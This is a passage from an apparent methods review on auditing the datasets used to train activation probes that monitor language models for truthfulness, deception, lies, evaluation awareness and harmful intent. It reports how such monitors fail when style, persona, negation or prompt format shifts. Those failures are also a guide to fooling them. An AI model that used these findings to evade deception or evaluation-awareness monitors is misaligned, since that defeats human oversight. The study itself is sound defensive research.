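The paper describes the attacks as performing "worse than chance" because a classifier without access to the model does better. A fairer conclusion is that these benchmarks can't show whether the attacks work. An attack could detect membership and still score lower than a word-counting classifier on data where dates reveal the answer. Testing whether the attacks work requires members and non-members drawn at random from the same pool. The paper recommends using models trained on the Pile or DataComp, which offer such splits.

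The paper also reports that Duan and colleagues and Maini and colleagues had found that some attacks failed once the time gap was gone. Duan and colleagues had also varied the gap and found that attacks improved as it widened. This is closer to evidence of cause than a single high baseline, because the attacks' scores changed with the strength of the cue.

### Removing the vocabulary or making it misleading

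A new dataset can contain the same confound as the old one. A probe that counts alarming words, for example, will transfer well if the harmful prompts in both datasets contain those words. *The Illusion of Intent* notes that probes for malicious intent in AI agents often score almost perfectly across datasets, and tests them by deleting the most predictive words. This lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models.

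This result is best treated as preliminary because its size is puzzling. A probe that has lost its only cue should score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the deletion pushed malicious prompts' scores below benign ones in over 90% of pairs. The deletion may have left malicious prompts with mostly benign-sounding words, or broken their grammar in a way that the probe associates with the benign class. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words from both classes would show how much of the fall comes from the editing itself. Until that control is run, the experiment is good evidence that the probes respond strongly to vocabulary, but only weak evidence that they respond to nothing else.

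Choo and colleagues tested probes on misleading words instead of missing ones, and the probes did better. Each request to an AI agent has three yes-or-no labels: whether the information must come from an external source, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether the request changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

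The researchers trained probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 queries and tested them on 920 others. A classifier using word counts scored 83.3%, one that also used character sequences scored 86.0%, and one using a sentence embedding scored 84.1%. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.0%. The dataset would fail an audit because vocabulary alone was enough to get most of the answers right.

For the second test, GPT-5 wrote queries whose wording suggests the wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires a search of live inventory, but the query gives the number. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the queries without seeing the intended labels and screened out ambiguous ones. The researchers fixed the final set of 220 before testing anything on it.

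| Accuracy on misleading queries (%) | Word counts | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| External source needed | 61.0 | 72.7 |
| Processing needed | 44.3 | 67.1 |
| Changes something in the world | 79.5 | 97.3 |
| All three labels correct | 38.6 | 60.5 |

The first three rows use only the queries designed to mislead on that label, so chance accuracy is 50%. Probes on three other models got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of the misleading queries. The stronger text baselines did no better than the word-count baseline.

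When the words became misleading, the probe lost 34 points and the text baseline, a word counter, lost 45, so the probe's lead doubled from 11 to 22. If the probe had only been a better word counter, its lead should have shrunk. It had evidently learned some of the wording, as the baseline's earlier score suggested, but also some of what the wording normally indicates.

The training data may have helped the probe generalise. In one half, which came mainly from existing benchmarks, the type of request correlated with the source, as in the harmful-prompt collections. The other half consisted of groups of eight queries about the same scenario, one for each combination of labels, so recognising the scenario did not help predict the labels. Training separate probes on the two halves would show whether the second half kept the probe from relying on cues in the first.

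However, the screening could have favoured the probes. It kept only queries for which Claude's labels matched the intended ones, so a language model can interpret the remaining queries correctly, and the probes use another language model's activations. The sentence embedding also comes from a neural network and scored only 37.3%, but that network is much weaker.

This design tests both the probe and the text classifier on the new data, which fills the gap that Wang and colleagues left. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) made the same comparison after training on synthetic conversations, and its word-based classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Tsatsos likewise trained probes and text classifiers on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested both on an independent set. A shared cue is a plausible explanation if both fail on the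 same new texts, but if only the text classifier fails, the probe has learned something that the words didn't provide.

### Whether the checks predicted failure

Most of these checks came too late to count as predictions. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes because their probes had already failed, and Fomin trained the source classifier to explain a gap he had already measured. Das and colleagues chose benchmarks after others had noticed a time gap in one of them. Choo and colleagues came closest to making a prediction because they fixed the misleading queries in advance, but they didn't use the text baseline to predict how much the probe's performance would drop.

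Studies that start from a probe's failure to generalise will naturally trace it to flagged datasets. They can't show how often probes trained on flagged datasets generalise well. In Garg's analysis, for example, the truth probes trained on number comparisons generalised well even though their dataset was flagged.

None of these studies scored a range of datasets for confounds and then correlated the scores with later drops in accuracy. The six datasets with official test splits in Fomin's study allow only a rough version of that comparison. If probes generalised worse when the source gave away the label, accuracy should have fallen most on the two single-class datasets. It fell by 20.1 and 16.6 points on those two, and by 25.4, 18.0, 2.5 and 1.2 points on the four mixed ones, so there is no clear pattern.

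A data check also gives a dataset the same score whichever language model the researcher probes, but probes' failures differ between models. When Fomin trained probes for two models on the same datasets, holding out InjecAgent, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

A proper test would fix the checks and the probing method in advance, apply them to many datasets, and measure each probe's AUROC on new data with both classes from the same source. It would need about 29 independent datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the check and the loss in AUROC, using a two-sided 5% test. With six datasets, it would have the same chance only if the correlation were above about 0.9.

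## Datasets that passed the checks and still produced brittle probes

Probes can also fail on new data even when their training data looked clean. For example, the examples in each class may have matched in length, or a classifier using only word counts may have scored near chance, but the probe still depended on something other than the concept. Often a suitable check existed and nobody ran it. Sometimes no correlation test on the training data could have revealed the problem, because the variable responsible was constant in that data.

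### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report in *Truth is Universal* that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested the classifier on negated statements and found that it failed. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

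Later studies repeated the experiment with statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". These do well in a text audit, since Garg's text classifiers scored near chance on most datasets of this kind. Adding a polarity column to the metadata table wouldn't have changed the result. Every row would read "affirmative", and a column can't have more information about the label than it has in total:

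I(polarity; label) ≤ H(polarity) = 0.

A column with the same value for every text has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair of texts is a tie. Combining it with other columns adds no information, so it also passes searches for exclusive-or patterns. Statistical software may report a p-value of 1 for such a column, which is easy to mistake for evidence that there is no confound.

To explain the failure, Bürger and colleagues added negated versions of six datasets and modelled the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the end of each statement as

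activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses with polarity.

In affirmative statements p is always 1, so the last two terms merge into τ(t_G + t_P). More affirmative statements give a better estimate of the sum but can never separate its parts. A probe that uses the sum as its weight vector gives a negated statement the score (measured from the average)

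τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If the two vectors are equally long, the score doesn't depend on truth and the AUROC is 0.5. If t_P is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones, which would explain the reversed rankings in Laubrock's study.

When Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics held out of training, t_G separated true from false statements with AUROCs near 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements but near 0 on negated ones. So the model represented truth in a form that holds under negation, but a probe could fit the affirmative data without isolating it.

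Marks and Tegmark (2023) had already found in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better than probes trained on the city statements alone, mostly because they improved on negated Spanish–English translations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one misleading feature could be the "close association" of a city with its country, which is positively correlated with truth only in affirmative statements.

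Topic can make a probe brittle, just as polarity can. Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations of city statements, and a linear classifier could still separate true from false. But a probe trained on what was left failed on other topics, even when the training data included negations. Some features evidently track truth only within one topic, and a dataset about a single topic can't expose them.

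Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. A column for this correlation would have pointed to a possible confound even without any negated statements.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A word counter can't detect this because the log-probability comes from the model, not the wording.

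The flag wouldn't have proved that truth probes rely on likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. They take this as evidence that the model represents something about truth beyond plausibility. Still, an auditor who had seen a correlation of 0.85 would have known to test the truth probe on improbable true statements, and negated statements are the easiest of these to write.

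### Deception probes and a change of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) asked four Gemma 3 models factual questions under two system prompts, one calling for honest answers and the other for false ones. He trained probes on the last token of the response to tell the two conditions apart. He then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot, and retested the probes.

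| Model | Text baseline | Probe, plain style | Probe, mean of eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.56 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.55 | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.49 | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.48 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Subtracting the published margins from the probe scores gives text baselines close to chance. With 400 test texts, the standard error is about 0.03, so the two larger models' data pass this check and the smaller models' data very nearly do. Style was constant in the training data, just as polarity was for the truth probes, so no correlation test could flag it.

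The probes were at the ceiling for every model, so their margin over the text baseline grew with model size only because the baseline fell from 0.56 to 0.48, and the lower value is within noise of chance. Kumar nevertheless reads the growing margin as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that increasingly differ from surface text.

A partial-input baseline on the system prompt would have been more revealing. The conditions differ only in that prompt, so the prompt always identifies the label. The published text baseline can't have included the system prompt, or it would have scored close to 1.

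There is good evidence that the probes detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe on the 27B model had an AUROC of 1.000 on the examples where the model did lie and 0.998 on those where it answered correctly. Kumar accepts that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime" but leaves open whether this includes an intention to deceive.

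He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The 27B probe's mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983. He concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but the new data doesn't account for all of the recovery.

The probes in that experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the probe trained only on plain text already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The added styles raised that average by 0.062. They may also have helped select the better layer, but most of the recovery came with the change of layer, which nobody could have predicted by auditing the dataset.

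### Lie detectors that track obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer 1,486 factual questions twice. Once the model was its usual assistant self, and once it played a persona who rejects the fact, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says, even if the persona would believe it, because a user receives the same false content either way.

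In the first version of the dataset, the system prompt alone predicts the label, because every false answer comes from a persona and every true one from the assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues note that several earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw. They therefore built a second version that puts both the true and the false answers under the persona's system prompt.

They also wrote three tests in which truth runs against a suspected confound:

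- Likelihood: the conversation includes a scoring rule that rewards false answers and a run of mostly false answers, after which the model finds the false answer more likely in every pair.
- Persona belief: the system prompt explains that "Nora" privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the correct sum is in round brackets while the wrong one is in square brackets.

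The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper counts eight earlier probes, but the table has nine rows for them because the probe trained on simple facts appears in two versions.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
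| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
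| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, with forced-opposite questions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe did badly on at least one test. On the compliance test, eight of the nine scored below chance, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The ninth ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests.

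The most instructive case is the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. Its dataset passes the partial-input check that the instruction-based datasets fail, since neither the system prompt nor the question predicts the label. The probe also held up well under the shared persona prompt. But in its training data, the true reply repeats information from the system prompt and the false reply contradicts it, so the true reply is always the one that agrees with the prompt. This cue is present only in the combination of prompt and reply, as with the paired code words of Feng and colleagues.

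The simple facts in chat format include negated statements, so they also pass the polarity check. The user asks the model to state a fact, so a completion complies with the request exactly when it is true. Nobody had recorded compliance in a column, which would have been identical to the label.

How much a probe relies on compliance also depends on the model. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored 0.03 on the compliance test with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.99 with Gemma 3 27B and 0.36 with Gemma 4 31B, although an audit of its dataset would have given the same result for all three.

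Likelihood is a confound in the persona data too. With the original prompts, the honest answer was more likely than the lie in 83% of pairs. A probe could therefore do well on this data by detecting either the system prompt or how expected the answer was.

For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", and labelled both possible answers by whether they were correct. They acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the three tests were expected, because they designed the training data to separate truth from those confounds. The persona results are better evidence, because the probe had seen no personas in training. Adding the new questions raised the AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.89 to 0.98.

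The training data doesn't explain all the differences in the table. With the same training statements, reading the end-of-turn token instead of the statement's last token raised the plain-text probe's score from 0.61 to 0.90 under the shared persona prompt. The low scores in that row are therefore partly due to read-out position.

The persona columns also depend on the definition of a lie. A probe meant to detect deception could reasonably treat a flat-earther's false statement as sincere, and von Klinski and colleagues would count that as an error. The compliance test is easier to interpret because the surrounding brackets don't change whether 7 + 6 is 13.

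Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related criticism of two of these deception probes, one trained on honest or dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. They argue that such probes can respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas or negative sentiment, and they test this on texts that are all honest. Like the HarmBench tests, this test has only one class, so it can't distinguish a shift in the scores from a failure to rank dishonest texts above honest ones. Testing the probes on both honest and dishonest texts with the same villain would distinguish the two.

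### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

Researchers have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined a common way of training these probes. The evaluation prompts came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the deployment prompts were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chats.

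The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, and the chat messages 113. Devbunova matched the lengths by sorting the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drawing an equal number of chat messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per class. Length was the only check this training set passed. A word or character classifier would almost certainly have separated lettered answer options and school mathematics problems from chat messages, but Devbunova reports no such baseline.

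To test the probe, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite chat messages in benchmark format. She also used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, as evaluation prompts in casual format. Then she trained another probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that each format occurred in both classes.

| Prompts classified as evaluation (%) | Trained with one format per class | Trained with both formats in each class |
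|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (evaluation) | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual first lines (evaluation) | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat messages (deployment) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat messages in benchmark format (deployment) | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The original probe had learned the format. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure produced almost no evaluation labels, so formality wasn't the cue. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites included an answer at first, which hid part of the probe's reliance on format. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

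The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the second probe no longer relies on format alone. It doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, because source still separates the classes perfectly in the repaired data, even if format now carries no information about the label. All the evaluation prompts come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and all the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, either directly or through DeepSeek-V3.

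The probe could therefore succeed with two narrower rules, one for each prompt style. Among casual prompts, it could separate lines of dialogue from requests to a chatbot. The dialogue lines are also shorter, so length may again be a cue. Among benchmark-style prompts, it could separate human-written questions from DeepSeek's rewrites, or school subjects from the topics people ask chatbots about.

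The probe classified 100% of the MuTual prompts as evaluation, which makes this more likely. The first line of a dialogue, without the rest of the exercise, gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. Devbunova calls it an approximation. If a reader couldn't tell that the line came from a test, a probe that always classifies it as evaluation is probably detecting MuTual.

Her results on other benchmarks support the same conclusion. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both benchmarks are test sets. This isn't conclusive, because many of those prompts could pass for real requests, but one wouldn't expect it from a probe that detects evaluation in general.

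Two quick tests would help. A text classifier trained on the repaired data, scored separately for each format, would show how well the wording still predicts the label. Holding out MuTual and testing on casual evaluation prompts from another source would show whether the probe detects more than which collection a text came from. Each chat message and its rewrite should also stay on the same side of the train-test split, since they share content and a label.

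### Harmful prompts with alarming words in both classes

XSTest was built to defeat keyword detection, and it largely does. Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt in the same fold as its unsafe counterpart. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679, and character sequences, the best text baseline, 0.728. The dataset therefore did reasonably well in the audit, and probes on four base models clearly outperformed the text classifiers.

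He then trained the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models refuse too readily. The test used 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts.

| AUROC | XSTest | OR-Bench | Lead over text, XSTest | Lead over text, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
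| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the ceiling is 1, the Llama probe recovered 66% of the headroom above the text baseline on XSTest and 8% on OR-Bench. The largest Qwen model's probe kept its full lead over that baseline. The same training set, with the same text baseline, produced one fairly robust probe and one brittle one.

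Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and at those thresholds the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

The checks did not compare XSTest with the prompts the probe would later classify. Many of XSTest's safe prompts use an alarming word in a harmless sense, whereas OR-Bench's benign prompts are about sensitive topics. XSTest has some safe prompts about sensitive topics, for example under definitions and historical events, but only 25 of each type. A probe trained on XSTest may learn to recognise a harmless sense of "kill" and still treat a sensitive topic as a sign of harm.

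Different labelling may explain part of the drop, since XSTest labels prompts by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse them, while OR-Bench takes its labels from its own moderation process.

### Why the checks missed

Some of these variables were missing from the audit because nobody had thought to list them. Compliance is the clearest example. It would have been easy to test, since it matches the label exactly in the chat-format facts.

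Polarity and style were constant in training, so a researcher could have listed both as possible confounds and still found nothing. Nearly constant variables have almost the same problem. If 1% of the statements are negated, polarity carries at most 0.081 bits of information about the label.

Likelihood and whether the model actually lied in Kumar's deceptive condition are both properties of the model's behaviour, so the words alone don't reveal them. To record them, the researcher has to run the model and inspect its outputs or probabilities, which the less demanding part of an audit avoids.

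### A coverage check for constant variables

A constant variable becomes visible when the researcher compares the training data with the texts the probe will have to classify. This takes a sample of those target texts, which don't need labels for the concept. For each value z of a variable, the researcher records its share q(z) of the target sample and counts the positive and negative training texts that have it, n₊(z) and n₋(z). A value counts as covered if both counts reach a minimum m. Then

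uncovered share = sum of q(z) over all values with n₊(z) < m or n₋(z) < m.

(Niven and Kao's "coverage", the share of items in which a cue word appears, is a different quantity.)

Suppose a truth probe has 750 true and 750 false training statements, all affirmative, and 25% of the target statements are negated.

| Polarity | Share of target texts | True training texts | False training texts | Covered |
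|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 75% | 750 | 750 | Yes |
| Negated | 25% | 0 | 0 | No |

Negated statements make up 25% of the target texts, and the training data doesn't cover them. If the probe is 95% accurate on affirmative statements and this carries over to the target texts, those statements contribute about 71 percentage points to overall accuracy. The negated ones could add anything from 0 to 25 points. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 71% to 96%, and the training data can't narrow this range.

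At least 50 texts per class is a sensible starting point, because an AUROC measured on that many can distinguish a working probe from one that has failed on that value. If texts share templates or sources, researchers should count those groups instead of individual texts.

The values of each variable have to be counted separately for each class. Devbunova's original training set contained both benchmark-style and casual prompts, but each format occurred in only one class. Every example therefore had a format missing from the other class, which makes the uncovered share 100%. Combinations of variables, such as negated statements about each topic, may need counting too.

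To find variables nobody listed, the researcher can train a text classifier to separate training texts from target texts and inspect its largest weights. In the truth example, "not" would be near the top. The classifier's score is less useful, because it will be high for almost any two collections. Each suspicious word or format is a candidate for a new row in the coverage table.

| Training data | Variable | In the training data | Correlation test | Coverage check |
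|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Polarity | Always affirmative | Can't flag it | Flags negated statements |
| Kumar's questions | Style | Always plain | Can't flag it | Flags any other style in the target sample |
| Benchmarks and chats | Format | One format per class | Flags it | Flags both formats |
| Devbunova's repaired data | Source | Each source in one class | Flags it | Flags every source |
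| Facts in chat format | Compliance | Identical to the label | Flags it if listed | Flags it if listed |
| City statements | Log-probability | Higher for true statements | Flags it if computed | Flags improbable truths if computed |

The check depends on the target sample. A monitor's operator can collect real traffic, but an ordinary week of it may contain no requests for answers in the style of a pirate. The researcher has to invent stress tests for such cases, and lists like the one from Gupta and colleagues are a useful place to start.

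Some failures remain unexplained even after several well-chosen tests. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but its AUROC was 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that further confounds are probably involved, but nobody has identified them yet.

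## Acting on the result and reporting it

When a check flags a possible confound, a researcher can repair the data, keep the data and report the floor, narrow the claim, or abandon the dataset. The choice depends on the kind of cue and the probe's purpose.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and to act on each flag before moving on, because a repair changes the results of every later check.

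| Order | Check | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duplicates, then source, template, length and format against the label | Texts, labels and the metadata table |
| 2 | Single words and phrases | Texts and labels |
| 3 | Text and partial-input baselines, with a permutation test | Texts, labels and grouped folds |
| 4 | Coverage check | A sample of the texts the probe will have to classify |
| 5 | Input-layer probe | The model's tokenizer and embedding table |
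| 6 | Log-probability and other properties of the model's behaviour | Running the model on every text |

The first five checks can run on a laptop. For comparison, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used 414 GB of storage for datasets and saved activations, and training the probes took up to two hours on a data-centre GPU.

### A worked example

This invented example uses the same 1,000 texts from two sources as the mutual-information example, but the label is now whether a prompt is harmful. Source A has 400 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, while source B has 100 harmful and 400 benign. No prompts share a template, so each prompt is its own split unit. The researcher wants a probe that screens messages to a chatbot.

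Source alone predicts the class with an AUROC of 0.80. Source isn't part of the concept, so she decides to repair the data. If each source had contained only one class, she would have had to abandon the dataset or collect the missing prompts.

The simplest repair is to keep 100 random prompts for each combination of source and label. This removes the correlation but discards 600 prompts, which makes the later checks less sensitive. The table lists the smallest AUROC that each option can detect with 80% power, calculated with the power formula. Classifiers with pooled cross-validation need the extra factor of 1.4.

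| Option | Prompts | Fixed score, such as length | Classifier with pooled cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Keep 100 per source and label | 400 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Keep all, compare only prompts from the same source | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Collect 300 more prompts for each small group | 1,600 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The third option is attractive because it requires no extra resources, but it corrects only the measurement. A probe trained on all 1,000 prompts could still learn the source, unless training counts each prompt from the two small groups four times.

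She keeps 400 prompts and reruns the first check. The question mark's AUROC, which was exactly 0.50 in the full dataset, is now 0.65.

| Prompts ending in a question mark | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 160 of 400 | 10 of 100 |
| Source B | 90 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
| Full dataset | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| After downsampling (expected) | 130 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

Within each source, harmful prompts are more often questions than benign prompts are. But source B has more questions overall and is mostly benign, so in the full dataset the two differences cancelled out. Testing within each source at the start would have revealed this.

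The second repair need not shrink the dataset any further. She goes back to the 1,000 prompts and, instead of drawing at random, picks 100 harmful prompts from source A, 10 of them questions, to match that source's benign prompts. From source B she picks 100 benign prompts, 90 of them questions, to match the harmful ones. She keeps all 100 prompts in each of the other two groups. The new dataset again has 400 prompts, and the label can't be predicted from the source, the question mark or the two combined. Requiring equal numbers for all eight combinations of source, label and format would have left only 80 prompts, because source A has just 10 benign questions.

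No single word passes the corrected significance test, but this is weak reassurance because the test can't flag rare words. A word-count classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.72, with its largest weights on words such as "poison" and "explosive". Removing the prompts that contain these words would remove clear cases of harm. Writing benign prompts with the same words would be better, but suppose the researcher doesn't have time. She keeps the data and reports 0.72 as the baseline for the probe to beat. If the probe later scores 0.90, it closes 64% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1, assuming a perfect score is achievable. If it scores 0.75, it beats the baseline by only about one standard error.

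Lee and Kondor made a similar choice. Word counts reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, which they attribute to distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, their transferred probes scored 0.97, 13 points above word counts, so the sentiment dataset provides better evidence that activations add something beyond word counts.

Finally, the researcher compares the training prompts with 200 real messages. Sixty of the messages continue an earlier conversation, which none of the training prompts do. She restricts her claim to opening messages, which leaves out 30% of the traffic. If the operator needs the probe for all messages, this dataset isn't enough by itself.

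A very high floor can also be a reason to restrict the claim. In the scoring data for *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, word counts separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The paper kept the data but concluded that a high probe score on it would be weak evidence for a latent representation. Anyone trying to show that a model represents more than wording would have been right to abandon the dataset.

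### Choosing a cut-off

A fixed rule, such as accepting any dataset whose text baseline has an AUROC below 0.6, would treat very different cases alike.

Researchers can usually fix a defect that lets the source collection give an AUROC of 0.55, but an AUROC of 0.75 from words like "poison" may be unavoidable. The baseline's score also matters only relative to the probe's. A modest baseline nearly matched Mendi and Bent's probe before the model reasoned, while the probes of Choo and colleagues had learned more than the wording despite a strong baseline. For a monitor that acts only on its most confident predictions, a serious cue can be present even when the baseline's AUROC is only 0.54, as the image-caption benchmark showed.

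Sample size also complicates the rule, because a measured 0.57 on 400 prompts doesn't establish that the true value is below 0.6. Supporting that claim at the 5% level would require a cross-validated score of about 0.53 or less.

The researcher should base the cut-off on the smallest effect that would change the conclusion. If she expects a probe to score about 0.85 and would consider a lead of 0.10 convincing, she can accept a text baseline of up to 0.75. She can set a much stricter limit for construction columns such as source, because nothing about the concept requires them to predict the label.

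*CONFIRM* (2026), a system that checks claims AI agents make from brain-imaging data, requires the analysis plan to name a reference effect. If the design couldn't detect that effect, the system labels the claim "under_powered" and withholds support. The default is a standardised difference of 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58 for normally distributed scores. When the researchers varied the reference effect from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of claims that passed the power check ranged from 17% to 99%. A pass therefore means little unless the report gives the reference effect.

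A confound audit needs a maximum score, but a cut-off borrowed from another study may be a minimum. For example, *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrasting examples for steering a model, keeps a pair only if a classifier can separate its two halves from the activations with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

### Auditing the data again after a repair

The question-mark example shows how one repair can expose another cue. Devbunova saw this in practice when she found that stray answers in her rewritten prompts had masked much of the probe's reliance on format.

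Repairs can also be incomplete. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examined benchmarks for telling human from AI text. A classifier given 27 surface features and no words reached a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997. On three subsets built from scientific papers, standardising line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes lowered the score by 0.199 to 0.268. Subtracting the largest drop from the lowest original score still leaves 0.565, so some of the signal must have come from other features.

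*CrisisFake* (2026) went further and reran its whole pipeline on disaster-related posts after the repair. Before the repair, seven formatting features separated human from AI posts with an AUROC of 0.784, higher than the main classifier's 0.733. After the researchers neutralised the cues they had identified, the main classifier's AUROC fell to 0.594. The rerun showed that well over half of the classifier's advantage over chance had depended on those cues.

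Rewriting by a language model can itself introduce a cue. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier separated paraphrased texts from their source distribution with an AUROC of about 0.97. The classifier relied on common words such as "of", "will" and "that", which a person looking for suspicious vocabulary would probably skip.

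The marks can also carry over from one language model to another. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which a search model has to find a restated mathematics problem. Gemini wrote the restatements. They trained one search model on pairs that Qwen wrote with the benchmark's own prompt, and another on pairs made by computer algebra. The first model found the right problem 45 percentage points more often on the benchmark's easy version. Training on language-model rewrites from two unrelated prompts recovered 30 and 22 of those points, but training on paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back recovered less than 2. Much of the gain therefore came from training on text written by a language model.

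Light editing may be safer than full rewriting. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) identified AI-written texts with about 92% accuracy, and removing the length features hardly changed that. As its title states, AI editing leaves no such consistent footprint. But edits can still leave a consistent mark within one dataset if the same model makes the same kind of change to hundreds of prompts.

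If a language model rewrites only the benign prompts, its style predicts the label. Rewriting equal shares of both classes with the same instructions avoids this, although the model may soften harmful prompts more than benign ones. The metadata table should therefore record whether each text is original or rewritten, and the text baselines should be rerun on the final dataset.

### Repairs in published probing datasets

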